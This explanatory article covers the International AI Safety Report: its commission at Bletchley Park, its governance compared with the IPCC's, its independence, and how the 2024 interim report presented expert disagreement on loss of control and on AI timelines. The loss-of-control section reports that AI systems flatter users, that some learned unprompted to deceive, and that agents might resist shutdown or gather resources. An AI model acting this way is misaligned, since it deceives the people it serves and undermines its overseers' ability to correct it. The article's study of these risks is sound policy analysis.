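# The International AI Safety Report: How It Reported Expert Disagreement and What Governments Did With It

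## How scientific reviews for governments work, and the climate panel as a model

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Governments agreed to support it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK, as host, commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Independent experts write the text, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations comments on drafts. The report describes what the technology can do, its risks and the methods for managing them, but does not recommend policies.

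Three editions have appeared, along with two short supplements called Key Updates.

| Edition | Published | Experts | Summit it served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | 75 | AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 |
| 2025 Report | 29 January 2025 | 96 | AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | – | None |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | – | None |
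| 2026 Report | 3 February 2026 | Over 100 | AI Impact Summit, India, February 2026 |

The expert counts cover everyone who contributed, including panel members and senior advisers. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) gives a count of 96, which officials rounded up to 100 on the UK government's web page for that edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The writing group is much smaller, with just over 30 people for the 2026 Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

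### Evidence synthesis

A review of this kind is an evidence synthesis. Reviewers gather the existing research on a question and state what it supports, but they run no new experiments. In a trial, researchers might let half the volunteers use a chatbot for a laboratory task, give the other half only a search engine, and measure the difference. Once several such trials exist, reviewers judge how far the results agree and how well each team did its work.

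Forecasters give a date or a probability for a possible future event. Reviewers may use forecasts, but they weigh them alongside other material. For the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues drew on work by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

A policy recommendation depends on a judgement about how much risk is worth bearing for how much benefit, and research cannot supply that judgement. Two governments could accept every finding in the 2026 Report and still pass different laws. The Report can therefore leave out recommendations and still be complete, and ministers can welcome its findings without committing themselves to anything.

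Reviews also lag behind their subject. Writing for the 2025 Report ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out the following month, OpenAI shared test results for a new model, o3, that were well above earlier scores in programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a chair's note at the front, asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the writing ended.

### How the climate panel produces a report

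The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) was the model for the AI report. Bengio names the panel as the inspiration in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and the UK government cited the panel's practice when it announced the report's guiding principles. Some politicians had already called for a climate-style panel on AI.

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988, and 195 states now belong to it. Like the AI report's writers, its authors review published research. Under the governing principles of the IPCC (2013), their reports should be neutral on policy. The two processes differ more in who controls them, because governments take part in almost every stage of an IPCC report.

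Experts first draft an outline at a scoping meeting. The member governments then decide whether to proceed, and they set the scope, schedule and budget. Governments and accredited observer organisations nominate authors, and an elected bureau of experts selects from the lists. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), the bureau may also choose people whom nobody nominated, and it should aim for a range of scientific views and regions. For the seventh assessment, now under way, the IPCC (2025) appointed 664 volunteers from 111 countries out of 3,771 nominees.

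The authors write a first draft, which outside experts review for about eight weeks. Any interested expert may register to comment. Experts and governments then review a second draft, which adds a draft Summary for Policymakers. Governments comment in writing once more on the final draft of the summary. Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors have dealt properly with the criticism. The sixth assessment drew 206,478 comments, according to the review factsheet of the IPCC (2024). Authors had to reply in writing to each comment on the first and second drafts, and the IPCC publishes the comments and replies alongside the drafts once a report is final.

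Then the governments meet to approve the summary line by line. Delegates discuss each sentence until they agree on it, while scientists in the room check that no change contradicts the underlying chapters. The IPCC's approval factsheet (2024) distinguishes this from "acceptance", the lighter procedure for the chapters themselves, in which governments endorse them as a balanced account without going through the wording. On the cover of the full volume, the IPCC describes it as accepted by governments "but not approved in detail".

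A full assessment consists of three such volumes and a synthesis of them. The volumes cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. Each cycle takes five to seven years. The seventh formally began in July 2023, and in 2025 the IPCC expected to finish it in late 2029.

Even that schedule is in doubt. Governments must agree the timetable as well as the text, and in October 2026 they failed to agree the timetable for the sixth time running, according to *Q&A* (2026) by the specialist climate publication Carbon Brief. They disagree over whether all three volumes should come out in time for the 2028 "global stocktake", the formal review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the loudest supporters of later dates for the volumes on impacts and emissions. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*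 (Bomzan, 2026) sets out the four remaining options, under which the volume on emissions would appear between September 2028 and July 2029. It also gives the argument for later dates, which is that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025 and the earlier dates would leave them less than three years. On 4 December 2026 governments agreed a budget for 2027 and put off the timetable talks until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

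Government consent gives the summary much of its authority, because a delegation that has publicly agreed to a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it later. But the need for consensus also lets a handful of governments hold up everyone else. The AI report could hardly have worked this way, because two months were enough to make a review in its field out of date.

### Fixed words for probability and confidence

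IPCC authors also share a vocabulary for uncertainty, known as calibrated language. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales, one of which is for likelihood, the probability that something happens or is true.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
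| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap on purpose. An outcome with a probability of 95 percent is both "likely" and "very likely", so an author who writes "likely" has not ruled out near-certainty. Authors may not write "about as likely as not" to mean that they do not know.

The other scale is for confidence, or how solid the basis for a finding is. Authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They separately grade the agreement as low, medium or high. Mastrandrea and colleagues draw the nine possible combinations as a three-by-three grid. Confidence rises towards the corner where robust evidence meets high agreement, and authors express it in five levels from "very low" to "very high". Different teams may reasonably assign different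 confidence levels to the same square, but each team must explain its judgment in the chapter.

Confidence and likelihood are easy to mix up. For example, we can have very high confidence that a fair die is unlikely to land on six. The confidence comes from knowing how dice work, and the likelihood is one in six. Under the guidance, authors should assign a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high.

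When evidence is limited and agreement is low, the climate panel gives no confidence level. Its reports state "limited evidence, low agreement" and explain why. For an AI question with little data and divided experts, this method would not produce a probability, but it would require the writers to state for each finding whether the problem was the evidence, the agreement or both. Readers need that information to judge whether more research would help.

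Two more recommendations in the guidance apply to any group of experts writing about a contested danger. Groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts. They also encourage authors to report on the tails of a distribution, the improbable outcomes at its far ends, because these can still matter a great deal if they are severe or irreversible.

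### The two processes side by side

The AI report's founding rules, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), are similar to the IPCC's on policy neutrality and breadth of views, but differ on most aspects of government control.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters as a whole | The chair decides on the final wording; the panel of nominees advises |
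| How long it takes | Five to seven years for a full cycle | About six months for the interim report; about a year between the two full editions |
| How authors word uncertainty | Fixed scales for likelihood and confidence | Ordinary words such as "plausible"; the 2024 rules set no scale |
| How dissent enters the record | Authors set out well-supported opposing views; governments may have differing views recorded | Writers state where and why experts disagree; panel members may have their views noted in footnotes or an appendix |
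| Who pays | A trust fund, with a budget that governments must agree; authors volunteer | The UK commissioned the report and supports its secretariat |

Under the AI report's rules, the writers should present disagreements among researchers in the body of the text. Members of the Expert Advisory Panel who still object to the near-final draft can record their dissent in the footnotes and appendix. An edition could therefore describe a fierce scientific dispute without carrying a dissenting footnote, or carry one without describing any such dispute.

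The AI report differs most visibly from IPCC reports in how it words uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues call it "plausible" that AI progress through 2030 will slow or stall, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically. An IPCC author would have to give each path a probability or state that the evidence did not allow one. A reader cannot tell from "plausible" whether the writers think a dramatic speed-up has a 5 percent chance or a 50 percent chance.

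Leaving the final decision to the chair allows the report to be produced quickly and protects the writers from a hostile delegation, but it also means that no government has signed the report. According to the disclaimer in the 2025 edition by Bengio, the text does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. The arrangement also depends heavily on the UK, whose government committed in January 2025 to keep providing the secretariat until the participants found a long-term international home for it. The UN has since created its own scientific panel with a broader remit.

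### What counts as use by a government

Soon after the interim report, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, used the experience with climate change to argue that a shared scientific understanding is an important first step towards collective action. If that holds for AI, we would expect governments to have acted on that understanding at some point and said so.

Two subjects in the report, loss of control and timelines, matter for deciding whether to act now or later. Loss of control means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, though each edition words the definition slightly differently. Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability. If one expert expects very powerful systems in three years and another expects them in thirty, they may agree entirely about the danger but disagree about how soon a parliament needs to legislate.

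Grounding use means that a government cites the report's findings as a reason for a decision to spend or legislate. The citation must appear in a document that is part of the decision, such as a spending review, an impact assessment or the explanatory notes to a bill. A footnote in a background chapter is not enough evidence, nor is a budget increase a month after publication. Dates can also rule out grounding use, since money committed in 2023 cannot have been based on findings from 2024.

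Deferring use means that a government cites the report's uncertainty, or a coming edition, as a reason to wait. A minister might tell parliament that a bill must wait for the next edition, or a department might reply to a consultation that the experts in the report have not settled the question. Delay alone does not show deferring use, since governments postpone laws for many reasons unrelated to science.

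Governments can use the same passage for either purpose. If a report describes the evidence on some risk as thin, one government might cite that finding when it funds more testing, which is grounding use, and another might cite it when it shelves a bill, which is deferring use. The 2025 Report calls the choice behind such cases the "evidence dilemma". In both cases the citation shows only the reason that officials gave. A ministry that had already decided may cite the report because it is convenient.

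A third category is praise without a decision. The forewords to the 2026 Report by Bengio and colleagues are clear examples. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, calls it "an essential tool for policymakers", and Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, writes that gaps in the evidence need attention. Neither names a law or a sum of money that follows from the findings. Official announcements often promise that an edition will "inform" discussions at the next summit, as the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* did before Seoul, but this is not a decision either. Placing a document in this category requires reading all of it and finding no decision tied to the report. The classification applies only to that document, because the same government may cite the same findings in a budget a few months later.

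## The commission at Bletchley Park and the rules for writing the report

### Calls for an AI counterpart to the IPCC

The idea of a climate-style panel had support in the AI industry. Two weeks before the summit, Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection AI, and Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, argued for one in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023). They wrote that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of how fast AI was developing and where its main risks lay, and they wanted politicians to understand the technology before regulating it.

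They proposed an International Panel on AI Safety that would regularly assess the state of AI, its risks and its likely timelines. The panel would not do its own research or propose policies, which they thought would keep it free of conflicts of interest and cheap to run. Computer scientists would lead it, rather than diplomats or political appointees. Because companies did much of the most advanced work, they would report to the panel, voluntarily at first.

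A fuller version followed on 27 October with seven signatories, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, wanted the panel to deal only with safety and security, and to protect intellectual property so that companies would feel comfortable sharing details. The panel would have no regulatory authority, and a stable funding base would allow it "complete analytic independence". Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, also called for a body modelled partly on the IPCC, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*.

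Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, took up the idea on 26 October. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) promised to propose a global expert panel, nominated by the countries and organisations attending the summit, which would publish a "State of AI Science" report. He argued that countries could not hope to work together on the risks without a shared understanding of them.

Sunak also said the UK would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead, the government would build up its ability to test AI models, and he announced a new AI Safety Institute to do this. The UK was therefore already treating uncertainty as a reason to fund research and hold off on legislation before any of the report was written. Sunak did not tell Parliament to wait for the report's findings, so this was not yet deferring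 use.

### What governments agreed to

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the EU issued the Bletchley Declaration. They committed to a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks from frontier AI, the summit's term for the most capable models. They also agreed to develop policies based on those risks, while accepting that each country might take its own approach. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) does not mention a report.

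A day later, the UK government, as chair of the summit, set out the mandate for the report in a one-page statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier AI* (2023). The countries present had agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report, with Bengio as chair and the UK providing the secretariat. The writers would also identify priorities for new research and publish before the next summit.

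The report therefore had thirty or so political supporters, but only the UK government commissioned it. Bengio describes his role as part of an "international mandate" that followed from a resolution of the countries at the summit. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says the countries welcomed "the UK's initiative" and names the UK's science and technology department as having commissioned him. Neither the declaration nor the statement obliged any government to pay for the report, respond to it or act on its findings.

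Agreeing to a review was also easier than agreeing to rules. According to the same summary, participants discussed several more ambitious ideas, including giving companies' voluntary commitments a legal basis and presuming a model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, but left them for later summits. They noted that future decisions on AI safety needed appropriate evidence, and the report was supposed to provide some of it.

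### Who decides what

The UK government published the report's "principles and procedures" on 1 February 2024. They applied to the interim report and to the full version due at the end of the year, with a review before any later edition. The table shows how they divided the work, with the numbers for the interim report.

| Role | Who makes the choice | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | UK government | Decides the scope, the writers and the final wording |
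| Writing group (16) | The chair, with advice from the secretariat | Drafts the text |
| Senior advisers (26) | The chair | Give the writers direction and advice |
| Expert Advisory Panel (32) | 30 countries, the EU and the UN, with one nominee each | Comments on drafts, in at least two meetings per report |
| Secretariat | UK government | Recruits, convenes the panel, collates its comments and coordinates edits |

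Sunak's plan was for experts nominated by governments to publish the report. Under these rules those experts only advise, so a government can nominate an adviser but cannot appoint a writer or veto any of the text.

According to the UK government's list of members, panelists were also to "share and promote" the findings in their own countries after publication. A nominee could therefore have to promote a passage they had objected to during drafting.

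The secretariat was based in the UK's AI Safety Institute, with support from one staff member at Mila, the Montreal research institute where Bengio worked. It mostly did administrative work, such as convening meetings and keeping to the schedule, but it also turned the panel's comments into edits and advised Bengio on making the text suitable for a policy audience. Condensing comments from 32 people gave the secretariat some influence over which ones were kept, even if the chair could overrule every edit.

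When panel members disagreed, the chair and the secretariat first looked for a consensus. If the panel's meetings did not produce one, the chair decided the substance. Members who still objected to the near-final version could then record their dissent. Only Ireland's nominee did so in the interim report.

### No recommendations

The commission ruled out recommendations from the start, and Bengio writes that he left them out "as requested". Suleyman and Schmidt had argued that a body without policies to defend would be more impartial. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), gives a different reason, which is that it is up to policymakers to weigh benefits against risks and decide how cautious to be. There was probably a diplomatic reason too, since China, the United States and the EU all supported the report and could hardly have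 all backed a text that favoured one of their approaches to regulation.

The writers did not keep entirely to this division of labour. In the conclusion of the interim report, they invoke the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious possible harm can justify action before there is proof of it. They say this makes it urgent to build a consensus and to invest in studying and reducing the risks. That is a view on how cautious to be, which the introduction had left to policymakers. They name no law or sum of money, so the passage arguably stays within the rules, but a minister looking for a reason to fund AI safety research could have quoted it as advice.

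### Only general-purpose AI

The commission covered "frontier AI", which in the Bletchley Declaration included narrow AI (systems built for one task or a few similar ones) if it was powerful enough to cause harm. The interim report leaves out narrow AI. It covers models that can perform a wide variety of tasks or be adapted to do so, and systems that run on these models or on specialised models derived from them. It focuses on AI at least as capable as the leading models of early 2024, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.

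A model that does many kinds of work counts as general-purpose even if all of that work is within one field, such as structural biology. "General-purpose" is also a much weaker term than "artificial general intelligence", which usually refers to a possible future system that matches or surpasses humans at almost all cognitive tasks.

Bengio and the writers chose this scope because they had little time, general-purpose AI was advancing fastest, and its risks were "less studied and understood". They acknowledged that narrow AI can cause serious harm, such as biased hiring decisions or car crashes. They also left out autonomous weapons, which other international bodies were discussing. In his closing note, Bengio stood by the decision but conceded that any subgroup of AI is hard to define cleanly.

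The choice affected how much uncertainty governments would find in the report, because reviewers who cover the least-studied part of a field will inevitably report many gaps. A reader who took the interim report as an assessment of AI in general would think there was less evidence of harm than there actually was.

### No input from companies

For the interim report, Bengio took no input from private sector representatives, "to avoid conflicts of interest". The proposals of October 2023, by contrast, would have had companies supply the panel with information. Excluding companies had a drawback, because they were driving most of the progress in AI and doing some of the research on its risks. Bengio acknowledged this and invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the next edition.

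Bengio kept companies from commenting on the drafts, but governments could nominate whomever they liked to the panel, and Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Group. One senior adviser, Pascale Fung, took up a post at Meta after contributing. The writers also relied heavily on research by companies, and could not avoid depending on what those companies chose to disclose. They put an asterisk beside every reference that an AI company had published, and beside preprints (papers released before peer review) if at least half the authors worked for one. All six chatbot-style models that they give as examples of general-purpose AI have an asterisked source.

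### Which sources the writers accepted

The rules allowed the writers to cite work that had not been peer reviewed, because the field was moving so quickly. Peer review, in which independent researchers check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, often takes many months, and the whole interim report took about six. Requiring peer review would also have excluded the technical reports in which developers describe their new models, which are often the only detailed account of how a leading model works and what it can do.

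The writers still had to restrict themselves to high-quality sources. The interim report lists six signs of quality:

- The work makes an original contribution that advances the field.
- It engages thoroughly with earlier research and interprets it accurately.
- It discusses possible objections in good faith.
- It describes its methods clearly and discusses the choice of them critically.
- It highlights the limitations of those methods.
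- It has been influential among scientists.

A peer reviewer would look for most of these, so the writers in effect did the reviewers' job themselves. The last criterion, influence, is less helpful. It puts new results at a disadvantage because influence takes time to build, yet the report accepted unreviewed work precisely to keep up with new results. It also favours well-known laboratories.

Some sources also did not meet the listed criteria. The references include announcements by Amazon and Anthropic of their own business partnerships, which are adequate evidence that a deal exists but do not discuss objections. The criteria make sense for research findings, and the writers evidently applied a looser standard to simple facts.

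The report also had no scale for showing how far each source fell short, a significant omission for a minister deciding whether to act on a finding. An asterisk marked sources written by companies, but did not indicate how much to discount them. In his closing note, Bengio wanted the next edition to be more explicit, in some cases, about how compelling a piece of research is given its methods.

### What the report cost

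The UK paid for the report, but no total cost is public. The UK government has published its contracts with Mila. The first was worth £200,000 and covered both the interim report and the 2025 Report. Officials concluded it on 16 August 2024, three months after the interim report came out. They held no competition because they considered Mila the only possible supplier.

The second contract, for the 2026 Report, was worth £720,000. According to the UK government's procurement notice, *International Resource* (2025), Mila would use the money to find, employ and pay the people who produced the report, including designers, proofreaders, copyeditors and the specialists who wrote it.

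The two contracts total £920,000, less than one percent of the £100 million with which the UK initially backed its safety institute. This total leaves out the cost of the civil servants in the secretariat and any time panel members gave that their own employers paid for.

### Was the report independent?

The UK government appointed the chair, paid for the writing, housed the secretariat and owned the copyright of the first two versions. Its science and technology department published the interim report in its own research series. The AI Safety Institute, which hosted the secretariat, also had a stake in the subject, because a government that worries about advanced AI has more reason to fund it. The institute was one of five organisations, all based in the UK, that the secretariat thanked for comments on the interim report.

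Bengio replied that the UK government had agreed the scientists would have "complete independence". The rules support this, since they gave ministers no vote on the text. The interim report also carries the same kind of disclaimer as the 2025 Report.

But the agreement did not cover the chair's own position. Bengio was a "direct Ministerial Appointment", according to the UK government's notice for the second contract, and in 2025 the science secretary agreed to extend his term by twelve months. Suleyman and colleagues had asked for stable funding so that nobody could put pressure on the panel. The report instead depended on one government renewing a contract and an appointment, so its chair could write what he liked in the current edition without being sure of producing the next.

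Other governments could also influence the report through officials on the panel. More than ten of the 32 members worked for ministries, public agencies or the European Commission, including Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce and Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser. Panel members' comments could change the text. On the day of publication, the UK government quoted Yi Zeng, an academic and the Chinese nominee, as being pleased that the report included his main suggestions. But the panel could only advise, and its breadth probably protected the report from government influence better than any rule, because it is hard to imagine a change that would have suited Washington, Beijing and Brussels alike.

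The doubt about Bengio himself is harder to answer, because he had public positions on the questions that the report was supposed to assess neutrally. In an interview with the Canadian news outlet The Logic the day after the summit, he repeated his call for a licensing regime for advanced models. He was advising both the Canadian and UK governments when he received the commission, according to The Logic's *Bengio's landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks*. He had also co-written the paper *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* with a group that included Sören Mindermann, the report's scientific lead, and four of the report's senior advisers.

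Experts tend to have opinions about their field, so a chair with no views on AI risk would have been a strange choice. Bengio also appointed people who disagreed with one another. The senior advisers included Stuart Russell, who has long warned about losing control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about the technology. But they were only advisers, and Bengio chose both them and the writers and decided the wording.

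The payment arrangements further increased Bengio's influence. The UK government said it hired the writers through Mila because they had to be accountable to him as chair. This kept them off the government's payroll, which helped their independence from ministers, but it also meant that writers who disagreed with Bengio were under contract to his institute.

The rules for the AI report call for an open process, but they do not require anyone to publish the drafts, the panel's comments or the secretariat's edits. Outsiders therefore cannot follow the editing as they can at the IPCC, which makes it harder to judge how much any of this mattered. No public evidence shows that the UK government changed a finding or that Bengio biased one, but readers have little chance of finding such evidence without those documents.

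## What the May 2024 interim report said about loss of control and the pace of progress

Experts disagreed about both loss of control and the pace of AI progress, and the two disputes overlapped. According to Bengio, people often judge the risks differently because they expect AI to advance at different speeds, or because they disagree about how society will respond and how well that response will work. One expert may consider loss of control unlikely because they expect AI progress to stall, while another expects engineers to solve the problem in time, which depends on somebody doing the safety research.

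### What the writers meant by loss of control

The interim report discusses possible futures in which society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even once they are clearly causing harm. An agent is a system that plans ahead, pursues goals and acts in the world by itself, for example by operating a web browser. Loss of control in this sense need not be catastrophic. The report compares it to computer viruses, which have long been able to spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse.

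The interim report described "broad agreement" that the AI systems of early 2024 posed no significant risk of loss of control, because their abilities were too limited. AI agents could carry out many simple tasks on their own but became unreliable when a task had many steps.

Some experts considered loss of control over future AI systems implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it improbable but severe enough to deserve attention. The interim report does not choose between these views. It explains that researchers had no agreed method for estimating the probability of loss of control, or for working out when AI might have the capabilities that would make it possible.

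### The arguments for and against

Much of the case for concern about loss of control starts from how developers train AI. They reward a system for doing well on a measurable stand-in for what they want, and it may learn to do that without doing what they want. Chatbots, for example, learn to shift their stated opinions towards the user's because users rate agreement highly. The interim report cites observations that this problem becomes more common in more capable systems, which can find more ways to reach an objective.

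Theorists had also found mathematically that many idealised agents, if they plan well enough, would resist human interference, gather resources and avoid shutdown, because doing so helps with almost any goal. There were a few real examples of related behaviour. In some case studies, AI systems learned, without being prompted to, to create false beliefs in others because this helped them achieve a goal.

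People might also give up control voluntarily. Businesses have economic reasons to automate even when the results are harmful, and officials might come to rely on AI agents for military or judicial decisions. According to the interim report, some people had also stated an interest in building uncontrolled agents on purpose.

The interim report also gave counterarguments to several of these points. Better tools for training and oversight had made some of the newer, more capable systems easier to control, so capability and control could improve together. Most of the mathematical results assume that an agent's goal is chosen at random, whereas developers have a lot of influence over goals. Philosophers had questioned whether even a random goal would lead to all of the predicted behaviours. The report concluded that the evidence for such behaviour under realistic conditions was still weak.

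Some researchers also argued that the field had made little progress towards the kind of AI that others feared. For this claim, the report cites a 2018 paper by Gary Marcus and a 2021 paper by Melanie Mitchell, two prominent sceptics about deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Both papers are older than ChatGPT and the language-model agents that the section is about, so neither can show how much progress there had been by 2024.

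On the other side, the interim report states that "some leading researchers" had emphasised scenarios in which society loses control. It cites *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* for this and for the idea that advanced agents might cause catastrophic harm. Bengio, the report's chair, wrote that paper with Mindermann and others. It had many other well-known signatories, so "leading researchers" is accurate, but a reader who skipped the references would not have known that the chair was one of them.

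The interim report notes that several hundred AI researchers had signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, but that the statement does not explicitly refer to loss of control. It then warns twice, within two paragraphs, that expert opinion cannot replace research. The warning is sound, but there was very little research on the probability of losing control, so the writers had mostly opinion to report.

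The interim report also said that if the risk is large, reducing it may require fundamental technical progress, and that it was unclear whether this would take many years of preparation. A government that waited for experts to agree might therefore run out of time to prepare.

### Two views of future progress

Developers had improved general-purpose AI mostly by scaling, or training larger models on more data with more computing power. According to Bengio, the computing power used to train a leading model was growing about fourfold a year and the amount of data 2.5-fold. Training methods were also becoming 1.5 to 3 times more efficient each year. Experts disagreed about whether continuing these trends would keep producing rapid progress or whether AI needed new scientific breakthroughs.

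The case for scaling rested partly on "scaling laws". Researchers had found that when they increased compute, data and model size together, language models got better at predicting the next piece of text, by an amount that could be forecast. Scores on broad tests rose as well. Early models did badly on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, but GPT-4 scored 42.5 percent two years after the test's release. Later work with GPT-4 raised the score to 84.3 percent, close to that of expert human testers.

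That last jump came from having GPT-4 write code and check its own answers, so it is not really evidence for scaling. It supports the related argument that developers can get much more out of a model after training it. The interim report says that many such techniques improved results on a given test by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Some researchers thought that much more compute, with perhaps a few moderate new ideas, could lead to AI that matched or exceeded humans on most cognitive tasks. For this view, the interim report again cites the paper by Bengio, Mindermann and others.

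Sceptics replied that deep learning lacked essential parts of intelligence, such as causal reasoning, common sense, the ability to form abstractions from limited data and a flexible model of how the world works. The interim report cites Mitchell again, along with Judea Pearl, known for his work on causality, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. If these researchers were right, human-level AI could be many years away, because major breakthroughs are rare and unpredictable.

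The sceptics could point to some strange failures. A model trained on the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" could not automatically answer the question "Who was the ninth Chancellor of Germany?" Some models had also done well on tests because the answers were accidentally included in their training data.

Neither body of evidence settles the question. Scaling laws describe past results, and nothing guarantees they will hold for much larger models. They also predict average performance far better than specific abilities, so a government could not use them to predict when a model could find security flaws in software. The sceptics' examples show mistakes made by existing models, which the next generation may not repeat. The interim report suggests that the two views are partly compatible, since AI could reason worse than most people and still be improving with each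 generation.

### Limits on data, energy and chips

Even if scaling works, developers need the resources to keep scaling. The largest technology companies had enough cash to make their training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger, but they also faced other constraints.

Developers were already training models on trillions of words, and some researchers believed a shortage of good online text could slow scaling by 2030. Several methods might ease the shortage. Training a model on the same text four times helps roughly as much as having four times as much text, although further repetition helps less. Adding computer code to the training data improved performance on language tasks about as much as doubling the language data. Developers could also train on AI-generated text, but this might amplify biases and might not improve capabilities as much as real data.

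Energy was a problem globally and locally. The International Energy Agency projected that AI would use at least 70 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, roughly what Austria or Finland consumes. The chips for a training run may also have to be close together, which would put a huge load on one part of the grid, and grids are slow to upgrade. One company had just bought a data centre with a 960-megawatt supply, enough for a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-4's. At the rate training runs were growing, developers would need more than that within a few years.

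Chip factories typically take three to five years to build, so supply responds slowly to demand. The price performance and energy efficiency of chips were improving by about 30 percent a year, too slowly to keep up with the compute used in training, which was growing fourfold a year. Developers were therefore scaling mainly by buying more chips.

The interim report describes each of these bottlenecks and what companies were doing about it, but gives no probability that any of them would stop scaling.

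### The projection for the end of 2026

The interim report's most precise projection was that, if recent trends continued, some models would use 40 to 100 times as much training compute by the end of 2026 as the most compute-intensive models published in 2023. Training methods would also be 3 to 20 times more efficient. Multiplying the two ranges gives a 120- to 2,000-fold increase in effective training compute.

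The compute figure is a simple extrapolation, since fourfold annual growth gives a factor of 64 over three years. The baseline is less clear, because the executive summary compares the future models with those published in 2023, while the chapter on capabilities compares them with models "currently published", and neither passage names a specific model. The largest model of 2023 with a publicly reported compute budget was Inflection-2, at about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If that is the baseline, the projection for 2026 is between 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

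The projection was about compute and gave no date for reaching any level of capability. Believers in scaling and sceptics could both accept it and still disagree completely about what the extra compute would achieve. Neither the section on future progress nor the one on loss of control included an estimate of when AI would reach human level.

### What "some experts" leaves out

The interim report's highlights say that "some experts" think a slowdown is by far the most likely outcome, while "other experts" think extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely". The phrase "possible or likely" is as vague as "plausible" in the 2026 Report. A researcher who gives extremely rapid progress a 5 percent chance could belong to both groups.

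The wording also omits how many experts hold each view. "Some experts" is accurate whether 2 percent of experts take a danger seriously or half of them do, and a minister would reasonably react differently to each.

Surveys could have helped. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers had contacted all 2,652 authors who published at two leading AI conferences in 2018. A much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), came out in January 2024, four months before the interim report. It received 2,778 responses from people who had published in 2022 at six leading conferences and journals.

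The survey ran in October 2023. To keep it short, each person got a random selection of the questions, so most results come from a few hundred to about 1,300 people. Different groups also got different wordings of some questions, to test how much the wording mattered.

The survey's question on timelines was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A year earlier, the forecast for the same question had put the 50 percent chance at 2060.

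Three questions were about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each respondent saw only one of them.

| Cause in the question | Responses | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. Depending on the question, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent.

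The survey question about control is the closest to the subject of the interim report, but it is narrower because it covers only failures of control that end in extinction or permanent disempowerment. Agents that nobody could stop but that did limited damage would meet the interim report's definition of loss of control, but would not count in the survey. A consistent respondent should therefore give loss of control, as the interim report defines it, at least as high a probability as the outcome in the survey question.

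Grace and colleagues also asked about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at everything, and 64 percent of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. About two-thirds thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 5 percent or more. Much of the uncertainty was therefore within individual experts, whereas the interim report's wording of "some" and "others" makes it easier to picture two groups, each sure of its position.

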